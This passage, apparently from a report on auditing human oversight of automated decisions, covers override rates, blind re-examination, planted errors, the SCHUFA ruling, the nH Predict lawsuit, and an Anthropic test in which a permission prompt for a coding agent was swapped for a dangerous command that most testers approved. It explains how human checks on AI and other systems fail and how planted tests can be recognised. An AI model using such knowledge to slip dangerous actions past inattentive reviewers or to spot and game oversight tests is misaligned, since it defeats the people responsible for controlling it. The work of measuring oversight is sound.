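An outcome pattern can also help settle a legal question. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

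The EU's restriction on solely automated decisions does not seem to apply if a bank employee makes the decision. A court in Wiesbaden therefore asked whether calculating a credit score could itself be the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court of Justice held that it could. The restriction applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated score, and no one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers with an insufficient score a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score had such a determining role in lending, the Court held that it was already a decision with significant effects, so the restriction applied to SCHUFA.

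As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court took this pattern from the referring court's description. It did not examine bank records itself. The pattern was enough to bring the practice within the law, but MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's own refusal.

The refusal rate among low scorers is more informative than the overall agreement rate. Suppose 100 people apply to a bank, 90 with adequate scores and 10 with low ones. If the bank lends to all 90 and to 5 of the 10, its decisions match the scores 95% of the time, even though it disregards half of the low scores. The Wiesbaden finding, that almost all low scorers were refused, covers only the cases where relying on the score would hurt the applicant.

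Even so, the pattern can't prove that lenders depend on the scores, because the scores may be accurate. If nearly everyone with a low score also has too little income or too much debt for the loan, a lender that checks each application independently will refuse nearly all of them too, and the score will make no difference to most of the results. The Court did not try to rule this out, and it did not decide whether SCHUFA's scores were accurate. Lenders' own records would not have helped much, since they don't show whether people who were refused a loan would have repaid it.

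This inference was probably reasonable for the Court's purpose, which was to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's act counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores as automated decisions, and the lender generally couldn't explain them because it doesn't have the information. A rule with that purpose can reasonably cover some lenders who would have refused the loan anyway. It would be much less fair to use the same inference to accuse a particular loan officer of failing to think.

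### Correct overrides and missed errors

An office that wants to know more than its override rate will usually check next whether its overrides were correct, because there are few to review. The results can be badly misleading. The three invented offices all have 98.6% agreement, and their override accuracy is as follows.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides that were right | 65% | 72% | 0.7% |
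| Errors caught | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 without review | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 with review | 6 | 94 | 15 |

Office B has the highest override accuracy, but its caseworkers miss nine errors in ten. Its program makes so many mistakes that even inattentive caseworkers catch some, and they seldom override a correct recommendation. If Office B published only the first row, it would look like the best-run of the three offices.

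Override accuracy can also fall when reviewers perform as well as before. Suppose Office A's developers cut its program's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the caseworkers keep catching 90% of errors and overturning 0.5% of correct recommendations. Their override accuracy drops from 65% to 15% because there are far fewer errors to catch. A manager might mistake this drop for worse reviewing and send the caseworkers for retraining.

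A caseworker who overrides only absurd recommendations may get a perfect score, because every override is correct, and still let through most errors.

Override accuracy helps answer the narrower question of whether review does more good than harm. When a claim has only two possible answers, each correct override removes a wrong decision and each incorrect one adds one, so review reduces the number of wrong decisions if more than half of the overrides are correct. Offices A and B pass that test, and Office C fails it badly. If wrongly refusing a claim does more damage than wrongly paying one, the office should weight the two kinds of override differently, and the break-even point moves away from half.

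### Minimum override rates

If reviewers who never disagree are suspect, an organisation might require a minimum amount of disagreement. Under Ghanem's rule, an operator who never overrides an imperfect machine is not reviewing, so the minimum is in effect just above zero.

There is a reasonable case for a higher minimum override rate. Disagreeing often burdens the reviewer, as with VioGén's extra report, and a minimum would counteract that. It would also make overrides an ordinary part of the job. When the error rate is known, it provides a principled way to set the minimum, because reviewers who catch at least 80% of errors must override at least 0.8 times the error rate. For Office B, where 10% of outputs are wrong, the minimum would be 8%, far above its actual override rate of 1.4%. For Office A, the minimum would be 0.8%, which it meets.

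Office C would also pass, with a minimum of 0.08%, although its review makes things worse. Meeting the minimum is necessary for good review but doesn't prove that the review is good.

A fixed minimum that ignores the error rate is much worse. Suppose head office requires caseworkers to override at least 5% of a program's decisions, but the program is wrong only 1% of the time. Caseworkers who caught every error would correct 10 decisions in 1,000 claims, then have to override 40 correct ones to meet the quota. The office would make 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, compared with 10 if it had no reviewers.

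Reviewers might choose whichever extra overrides are safest for them. Martínez Cristóbal argues that officials who depart from an algorithm take the blame alone if something goes wrong, such as a prisoner committing a crime on leave. A prison validator with a quota would be safest raising risk ratings, so prisoners with correct low ratings could lose their leave. In a benefits office, caseworkers could change payments by £1, which would raise the override rate without correcting any serious errors.

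The ICO seems to have avoided this problem. Its expectations for human review include target accuracy rates and a way to overturn the decisions of "one rogue human reviewer", but no minimum override rate.

The override rate works better as a warning sign, if managers allow for chance. Suppose 50 caseworkers each have a true override rate of 1.4% and review 200 claims a month. Each has about a 6% chance of overriding nothing that month, so about three of them will have no overrides by chance alone.

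With more cases, chance is no longer a good explanation for large differences. If an office assigns claims at random and one caseworker overrides 5 of 5,000 while colleagues average 70, that caseworker is reviewing differently. The same is true of one who overrides 300. A sudden change across the whole office is a reason to examine the program and the rules as well as the staff.

It is still unclear which caseworkers are reviewing poorly. In Office A, the caseworker with 5 overrides is almost certainly missing errors that colleagues catch. In Office C, where nearly every override is a mistake, the same person may be the best reviewer. The manager can find out only by sampling the claims, including ones that everybody approved, and working out the right answers.

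## Re-examining a sample of decided cases

An office can check whether approvals were right by having other people decide some of the same claims again. This takes far longer than counting overrides, but it can reveal wrong recommendations that caseworkers let through. It can also cover months when nobody expected a check, so caseworkers had no reason to be more careful than usual.

### How the check works

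The manager starts by drawing two samples, one of approvals and one of overrides. A single random sample of 200 claims would contain about three overrides, too few to learn much from, so it makes sense to draw 100 of each. The manager has to pick the claims within each group at random, because a supervisor who chooses the files may avoid messy ones, and a manager who chooses claims that led to complaints will find more errors than is typical.

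Someone then removes the recommendation and the caseworker's decision from every file, because either could anchor the new examiner. This includes anything that reveals the decision, such as a refusal letter or a payment record. Shuffling the approvals and overrides together also helps, because an examiner who knows that a caseworker overrode the program has a hint that something was wrong.

People who know the rules but had no part in the original claims decide each one again, using the law as it stood at the time. The manager has to choose whether they may look beyond the original file. They can find mistakes in the file itself only by doing so, but it would be unfair to blame the caseworker for missing those mistakes. An office could therefore ask for one answer from the file alone and a second after further enquiries.

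The examiners also make mistakes, which matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose they get 1% of claims wrong. In 1,000 of Office A's approvals, they would probably find the one surviving error, but they would also wrongly dispute about 10 correct decisions. Counting all 11 as errors would make the office look about ten times worse than it is. A second examiner should therefore settle each disputed claim without knowing which answer came from the caseworker. The second examiner should also check some undisputed claims, which could catch errors that both the caseworker and the first examiner missed.

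### A hundred approvals and a hundred overrides

If the examiners' final answers are correct, the three invented offices would produce these results on average.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in 100 approvals | 0.1 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Chance of finding none | 90% | 0.007% | 91% |
| Right decisions in 100 overrides | 65 | 72 | 0.7 |

A sample of 100 approvals from Office B will almost always include at least one error. About 9.1% of the office's approvals are wrong, so the chance of finding none in 100 is 0.909 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 14,000. Even a sample of 50 would include at least one error more than 99% of the time, and re-examining 50 claims at half an hour each would take only 25 hours.

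A sample with no errors is weaker evidence of how good an office is. If re-examining 100 approvals turns up no errors, the share of all approvals that are wrong could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That is roughly 30 times Office A's true rate.

This sample measures the quality of approved decisions, which is nearly the same in Offices A and C, so the two look alike. It can't show whether that quality comes from the caseworkers or the program. The sample of overrides distinguishes A from C, but on its own it would make Office B look best, so the manager needs both samples.

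Together they also give estimates of the system error rate and the catch rate. Let q be the share of approvals that turn out wrong and v the share of overrides that turn out right. If each claim has only two possible answers, every wrong output is either a wrong approval or a right override, so:

e = (1 − r)·q + r·v

c = r·v/e

Suppose the examiners find 9 wrong decisions among Office B's approvals and 72 right ones among its overrides. Wrong approvals then make up 98.6% × 9%, or about 8.9% of all claims, and right overrides make up 1.4% × 72%, or about 1.0%. The automated outputs therefore have an estimated error rate of 9.9%, and the caseworkers caught about a tenth of the errors. Allowing for chance in the sample of approvals, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Even 17% would be a bad catch rate, so 200 files are enough to reach a conclusion about Office B.

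Re-examining the same number of files at Office A would leave its catch rate almost unknown. If the examiners find no wrong approvals and 65 correct overrides, the simple estimate is that caseworkers caught every error. But an error-free sample of 100 approvals can't rule out that 3% of all approvals are wrong, and in that case caseworkers caught only about 24% of errors. Re-examining 3,000 approvals would typically find three wrong ones and narrow the range for the catch rate to about 76–98%.

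The catch rate is even harder to measure in Office C, where the program makes one error per 1,000 claims. Examiners would have to review about 30,000 randomly chosen claims to find 30 wrong outputs, which would take 15,000 hours at half an hour per claim. Planting known errors is more practical in such an office.

An office can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from groups where it expects errors, such as self-employed claimants. It then has to weight each group's result by that group's share of all claims, or its estimate of the overall error rate will be too high.

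### Re-reviews of medical visits

Korom and colleagues (2025) used a blind re-review in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that flagged possible mistakes during a visit and left the decision to the clinician. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

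That is good evidence about the final decisions, but the physicians judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. Counting errors in final decisions also doesn't measure how often clinicians rejected bad advice. To measure that, the physicians would have to judge the tool's advice in the same visits.

In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations in AI-Assisted Virtual Urgent Care Visits*, Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) had experienced physicians score the AI's first recommendation and the treating physician's final one for 461 online visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The two recommendations matched in 57% of visits. The scorers rated the AI's recommendation optimal in 77% of visits and the physician's in 67%, which suggests that much of the physicians' disagreement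 did not improve care. But the scorers knew which recommendation came from the AI, so their opinion of AI may have affected the gap. The researchers also did not know whether the treating physicians had looked at the AI's recommendations.

### When nobody can supply the right answer

Re-examination compares past decisions with a *reference answer*, the one the examiners settle on. For a benefit with a fixed income limit, careful people with the payslips should nearly always reach the same answer. In other work, experts often disagree. If two examiners working separately give different answers in 8 of every 100 cases, and they disagree with 9 of every 100 approvals by reviewers, most of those 9 may reflect ordinary differences of opinion. An auditor should therefore measure how often examiners disagree with each other before blaming reviewers for disagreeing with the examiners.

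Some decisions have no single right answer. Two sensible managers could hire different people from the same shortlist. As with RisCanvi's risk ratings, the examiners should instead ask whether a careful person could have made the decision. They will not always agree on that either, so reporting a range is better than forcing a verdict. If all three examiners reject 3 of 100 approvals, and two of the three reject another 5, the auditor can report that between 3 and 8 were wrong.

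Later outcomes can settle some disagreements among experts, but only when the decision allows the outcome to occur. An applicant who is refused a loan, for example, can neither repay it nor default. Suppose a bank lends to 900 of 1,000 applicants and refuses the other 100 because of low scores. If 27 borrowers default, the bank knows of 27 loans it regrets. It doesn't know how many of the 100 refused applicants would have repaid, so the total number of decisions it would regret is anywhere from 27 to 127. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem. Examiners can judge from the file whether a refusal was reasonable, but they can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid.

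The bank could lend to 20 of the 100 refused applicants, chosen at random, and wait to see how many repay. If 12 do, it can estimate that about 60% of the refused applicants would have repaid, though with such a small sample the range is roughly 39–78%. The bank would lose money on the other eight loans. A prison service could hardly justify a similar experiment, because it would have to release randomly chosen prisoners whom it considers dangerous.

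The benefits office doesn't have this problem, because paying or refusing a claimant doesn't change whether their income last March was above the limit.

### Appeals and the nH Predict lawsuit

In an appeal, someone else considers the decision again and may reverse it, but appealed decisions aren't a random sample because claimants choose which ones to appeal. Claimants have little reason to appeal a decision that wrongly favours them.

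A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, shows how little appeals can establish about an automated system. It concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the US public health insurance for older people. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they and the estates of deceased patients alleged that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off care, knew it had "a 90% error rate", and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions.

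Posts repeating the 90% figure spread again in September 2026. Potter (2026) explained in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs alleged it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

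Even if both figures are right, we can infer almost nothing from them about the denials that patients didn't appeal. Out of every 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Assuming the appeals reached the right answers, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all 9,980 unappealed denials were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

Narrowing that range requires an assumption about who appeals. If patients with a wrongful denial are 10 times as likely to appeal as those with a correct one, a 90% success rate implies that about 47% of all denials are wrong. If they are 100 times as likely to appeal, the figure is about 8%. A strong case probably encourages people to appeal, but the patients here were often old and very ill, and some with strong cases may have been unable to do so.

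The two figures also describe different groups of patients. The plaintiffs took the 0.2% from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. According to AIS Health's *ACA Marketplace Plans Deny Over 16% of In-Network Claims in 2021* (2023), marketplace customers appealed 90,599 of more than 48 million denied claims, and insurers upheld 59% of the denials they reconsidered, which means they reversed about 41%.

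Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole, but they cover every service that needs prior approval and don't isolate nH Predict. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reported that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. The same arithmetic puts the share of wrong denials between 9.3% and 97.8%. This lower limit is high enough to be worrying, but KFF notes that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a required document. In that case, the denial could have been correct based on the file the insurer had.

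The success rate also varies between insurers, from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. That could reflect how well the insurers decide cases, but also how they handle missing paperwork and which patients appeal.

UnitedHealth Group denies the plaintiffs' account. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the company rejected both figures and said that the 90% appeared to relate to market-wide data rather than its own plans. It had said earlier, in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), that care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care and refer doubtful cases to physicians. Only physicians can deny coverage, according to the memorandum, and they do so "without relying on nH Predict".

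If that is accurate, a reversed denial is a physician's mistake, and the reversal rate can't be the tool's error rate. The tool could still affect denials indirectly, because the company says coordinators use it to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs care. An earlier check gives a physician an earlier chance to end coverage. A high reversal rate also wouldn't prove the plaintiffs' further claim that human review was lacking, since physicians could have read every file and applied the coverage rules too strictly.

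The case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, shows a problem with using appeal outcomes to judge whether a denial was correct. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and according to Potter, his family paid for nearly a year of care after UnitedHealth stopped paying. In its answer to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth confirms that appeals were filed on his behalf and that his later care remained uncovered. If a denial counts as wrong only when it is reversed on appeal, his counts as correct, although his estate is suing over it.

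The court has not decided who is right. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let two contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required the company to hand over many internal documents, including some on how it evaluates and pays staff. It deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

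That order also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs nH Predict, in 2019. This is stronger evidence than the appeal figures because it doesn't depend on which patients appealed. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the tool, and the additional denials could include correct ones as well as wrong ones.

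As of early September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action. In May, the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). She has since extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later.

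Because the surviving claims concern who made the decisions, the case could end without anyone establishing how many denials were wrong. Re-examining a modest sample would tell us much more about that than the appeals do. Suppose independent physicians reviewed 100 randomly chosen denials that nobody had appealed, without seeing the tool's prediction or the outcome, and judged 30 of them wrong. The wrongful-denial rate among unappealed cases would lie between about 22% and 40%. UnitedHealth has said it will produce, or has offered to produce, a sample of patients' administrative records. Whether those records could support such an estimate depends on how the company draws the sample.

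## Planting known errors in the queue

Re-examining claims is a slow way to measure the catch rate in Office C because its program makes so few mistakes. The office can avoid most of that work by using *planted errors*, which are cases it knows to be wrong and puts into a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches them.

The share of planted errors that reviewers override is a direct estimate of the catch rate, c. If an office plants 20 wrong refusals and caseworkers override 15, the estimate is 75% regardless of the system's error rate, and the office doesn't need to search through old approvals to get it. But the estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones, reviewed under similar conditions, so its usefulness depends heavily on how the office builds and inserts them.

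### Building and inserting the errors

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends that an organisation first specify the class of errors it cares about and when reviewers have to detect them. If natural errors of that class are too rare, the organisation can plant some in cases it has otherwise verified. Software engineers similarly test programs with planted faults, and nuclear reactor operators face simulated emergencies when they requalify.

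The benefits office could copy an old claim that examiners have confirmed it should pay, change the claimant's name and other identifying details, and replace the correct recommendation with a refusal. The caseworker must be able to find evidence of the mistake, such as payslips that show £940 when the program's altered summary gives £1,100. If the office altered the payslips too, a careful caseworker would also refuse the claim, and the test would not measure attention.

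The planted claims then enter the ordinary queue unannounced, on different days and among claims of the same type. It seems fair to tell caseworkers that the office runs such tests, as long as they don't know which claims are tests or when to expect them.

The office should record more than the final decision. A caseworker might override the planted refusal because of an unrelated misunderstanding and catch the error only by luck. Another might notice the error but approve the refusal anyway to avoid filling in an override form. A log of the documents each caseworker opened, and a short conversation afterwards, can help distinguish these cases. The office also has to decide beforehand whether sending a claim to a supervisor counts as catching the error.

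Some of the test claims should have correct recommendations. Otherwise, a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* therefore calls for scoring false alarms as well as misses.

The software has to stop each test decision before it produces a letter or a payment. Using a copied claim helps, because no real claimant is waiting for the answer. The office should also keep test decisions out of its published agreement rate and the data it uses to retrain the program.

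The toolkit from the ICO, the British regulator, includes a slightly different option called "mystery shopping", in which someone supplies misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". This would be a useful test of whether a reviewer sticks to a correct objection, but it would never be applied to a reviewer who never objects.

### What 20 planted errors can establish

With 20 planted errors, Office A's caseworkers should catch about 18 and Office C's about 2. These counts will vary by chance, but not enough to make one office look like the other. If a manager treats 10 or more catches as a sign of careful review, the chance that Office C reaches 10 is less than one in 100,000.

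Telling similar catch rates apart requires planting more errors. If caseworkers catch 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is roughly 68% to 99%. An office with a true catch rate of 75% would catch at least 18 of 20 about 9% of the time.

Caseworkers who catch all 20 planted errors could still have a true catch rate below 100%. If that rate is c, the chance of catching all 20 is c^20, which is 5% when c is about 86%. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the catch rate is therefore about 86%. To raise that bound to 95%, caseworkers would have to catch 59 planted errors out of 59.

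A perfect score also makes the agreement rate much more useful, because it makes it possible to calculate r/c, the limit on the system's error rate. With 1.4% overrides, at most about 2.3 errors per 1,000 claims then survive review, assuming that caseworkers catch the program's own errors as often as the planted ones.

Office B's caseworkers would also catch about 2 of the 20 planted errors, so the test can't distinguish Office B from Office C. It would show that caseworkers in both offices miss most errors, but not that B's program makes a hundred times as many errors as C's. Re-examining a small sample of approvals would reveal that difference. Together, the two checks can identify an accurate system with inattentive reviewers, which neither the agreement rate nor the quality of the decisions can do alone.

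An office's catch rate is an average, so a rate of 50% could mean that every caseworker catches half the errors, or that half of them catch everything and the other half nothing. Each case would need a different remedy, but 20 errors spread over 50 caseworkers are too few to tell them apart, because most caseworkers would see one error at most.

### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

In an August 2026 article, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. The 97% approval rate is compatible with either careful or reflexive users, because most of the commands are probably safe. The rejected plans show that users don't agree to everything. They are weaker evidence that users neglect the permission prompts, since people can reasonably reject a harmless plan if they want something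 done differently.

Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the approval rate as 93% and used the term "approval fatigue" for users ceasing to pay close attention. A fall in rejections from 7% to 3% could reflect growing fatigue, but it could also reflect fewer bad commands from the agent or a change in the mix of prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allow some shell commands without a prompt.

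Anthropic also ran an experiment that provides much better evidence. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

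Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. With so many testers, the margin of error is small, giving a range of about 12% to 16%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The evidence for inattention is the 13.6% rather than the 97%, because the 910 testers who approved the planted command missed something, however many safe commands they had rightly approved before it.

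Users reject 3% of ordinary prompts, and someone who rejected 3% at random would also stop 3% of dangerous commands. A catch rate of 17% early in a session therefore suggests that some testers were reading, while 5% after 50 prompts is not much better than random. The comparison is loose because the 3% comes from real users and the catch rates come from hired testers.

The test setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were working in an environment made for the study, so some may have approved a destructive command because it did not threaten their own code. But people who know they are being evaluated may also try harder than usual, and more of them would presumably have approved a less obviously dangerous command.

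Fatigue is the natural explanation for the fall during the session, but differences between testers could also explain it. The article doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make each change, and testers who click quickly may get through more prompts. If so, they would be overrepresented among those who met the command late.

Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most permission prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. That doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, with users working on their own projects. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that both their automated monitors and their human reviewers miss.

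### Heart sounds and a failing classifier

An office may also want to know what reviewers would do if the system broke down altogether. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of what appeared to be an AI system.

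The researchers had edited the system's answers by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. They told the physicians only that it had been 96% accurate in validation. Half the physicians saw the system's answer before giving their own. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the system's answer and could change their minds. For the last ten recordings, the picture of the sound came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign that something was wrong.

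Every output in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy there, 58%, is also the share of errors they caught. A physician who always accepted the system's answer would have scored zero, so this was not wholesale rubber-stamping, although tossing a coin would have given 50%.

We can roughly estimate their false override rate from the first block, where the physicians were right 81% of the time and the system 90%. They must have rejected nearly 10% of its correct answers if they always missed its one error, and about 21% if they always caught it. Both figures are well below 58%, which suggests that they could sometimes tell its wrong answers from its right ones. They may have become more willing to override later, but we can't tell from the last block because it contained no correct outputs.

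Making physicians commit to an answer first did not help. In the last block, that group caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the system's answer first caught 65%. The first group's unassisted answers were more accurate than the ones they gave after seeing the system's, so they often classified a recording correctly and then switched to the wrong answer. Their confidence also fell, although their unassisted accuracy held steady across the four blocks. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

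After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse. Physicians had overridden more than half the errors in the last block, yet most apparently hadn't realised that the system was failing. Caseworkers in the benefits office might likewise keep correcting a misapplied savings rule without telling anybody that the program needs fixing. A planted-error test should therefore record both how many people override the error and whether anyone reports the problem.

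The blocks always came in the same order, so the researchers couldn't rule out order effects. They also couldn't separate the effect of the ten wrong answers from that of the mismatched pictures. The physicians had no patient to examine, whereas a clinic gives them more information but also more distractions. Experience made no difference to the results, which is some reassurance about including students.

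### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have long planted errors in live work. Under *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's belongings, and the screener should flag it. The weapon exists only on the screen, so a miss puts nobody in danger.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) called for a minimum and a maximum percentage of bags with fictional threats, and for the system to tell screeners whether they had responded correctly. It also called for a library of images that grows and changes regularly, so that screeners don't learn to recognise them. The detailed requirements are in a secret annex. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

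Reported detection rates are high. Screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), which also cites earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%.

They also asked 51 of the airport's screeners to judge 600 of these images. After correcting for how they had sampled the images, they estimated that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the position or angle of the weapon was wrong, so a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The problem was mostly with images of loose items in trays, 65% of which looked unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases.

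Riz à Porta and colleagues concluded that the detection rate probably overstates how well screeners would find real threats. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, all the misses were among the other 66% of images, and the detection rate for those was (88 − 34)/66, or about 82%. The unrealistic images therefore raised the overall rate by at most about 6 percentage points.

Real threats may still be harder to find than the realistic images, because a person smuggling a bomb chooses how to hide it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, but it is a reason not to treat 88% as the detection rate for real weapons.

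Projected threats are more reliable for comparing screeners. Screeners who detect more of them also tend to do better in a separate certification test. A benefits office could use planted errors to compare caseworkers, if each caseworker got enough of them and the errors were equally difficult.

### Artificial errors and recognisable tests

The airport results illustrate the main objection to planted errors, which is that they may not resemble real ones. People can only plant errors they think of, and an error that is easy to think of is probably easy to notice. If everyone in the office wrongly believes that a student grant counts as income, nobody will plant a claim to test that belief.

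This objection weakens good results more than bad ones. Caseworkers who catch 19 of 20 crude errors may still miss subtle ones, but those who catch only 2 are unlikely to do better with subtle ones. Anthropic's testers missed a command that the company described as clearly dangerous, so the command's artificiality does little to excuse the result. Planted errors can also be unfairly difficult, so the office should check beforehand that competent people with enough time can find them.

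Ghanem suggests that auditors measure the problem by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 means that the planted errors are a good guide. If caseworkers miss 10% of planted errors, but a blind re-examination finds that they missed 40% of the system's own, the ratio is 4 and the planted errors are far too easy to catch. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of error, and again whenever the system changes.

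This works well in Office B, which has plenty of natural errors. Office C has hardly any, so it can't easily check its planted errors against natural ones. It could at least base the planted errors on mistakes found through appeals and complaints, or on those made by an earlier version of the program. Those errors are real, though limited to ones that somebody eventually noticed.

Reviewers might also learn to recognise a test. Bassetti, an ethnographer, reported that airport screeners identified some projected threats because they looked artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues later interviewed nine screeners, none of whom had noticed other clues, such as a delay or a noise from the computer. Caseworkers could recognise a copied benefits claim by an old form, a claimant who doesn't appear in other databases, or a reference number out of sequence. A caseworker who spots a test may also quickly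 tell the rest of the office.

If that happens, the score can rise while review of ordinary claims stays the same or gets worse, because caseworkers may start looking for signs of a test instead of errors. Ghanem advises keeping the test cases confidential and replacing them regularly. The office could also mix planted errors with genuine ones, show them to a few experienced caseworkers who won't be tested, and ask which are which. If they do no better than guessing, reviewers in a hurry are unlikely to spot the planted ones.

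### Rare errors and frequent tests

Even realistic errors can give a misleading result if there are too many of them, because people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

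Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, but that rarity does not reliably affect how well they tell targets from other things. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not clearly differ from novices. Published estimates of the effect are probably somewhat too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

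Psychologists measure the ability to distinguish with d′, which *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* also uses for reviewers. In the terms used here:

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a caseworker has a d′ of 2.5 and overrides 0.5% of correct recommendations (f). The formula gives a catch rate of about 47%. If frequent tests make the same caseworker more suspicious and f rises to 2%, the catch rate rises to about 67% with no change in ability.

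Whether that is an improvement depends on the program. At a 10% error rate, the more suspicious caseworker catches about 20 more errors per 1,000 claims and overturns about 14 more correct recommendations. At a 0.1% error rate, the same caseworker catches 0.2 more errors and overturns 15 more correct recommendations. This is another reason to include correct cases in the test.

Planting errors can therefore make reviewers look better at catching them than they usually are. If Office C plants an error in one of every 20 claims for a month, its caseworkers see about 50 times as many errors as usual. They may catch 40% of them that month, then go back to catching 10%. The 40% would be accurate for that month but too high for the rest of the year.

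If the office keeps planting errors indefinitely, the higher catch rate may be a real benefit. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among shapes that resembled an L. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones, which raised the overall share to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

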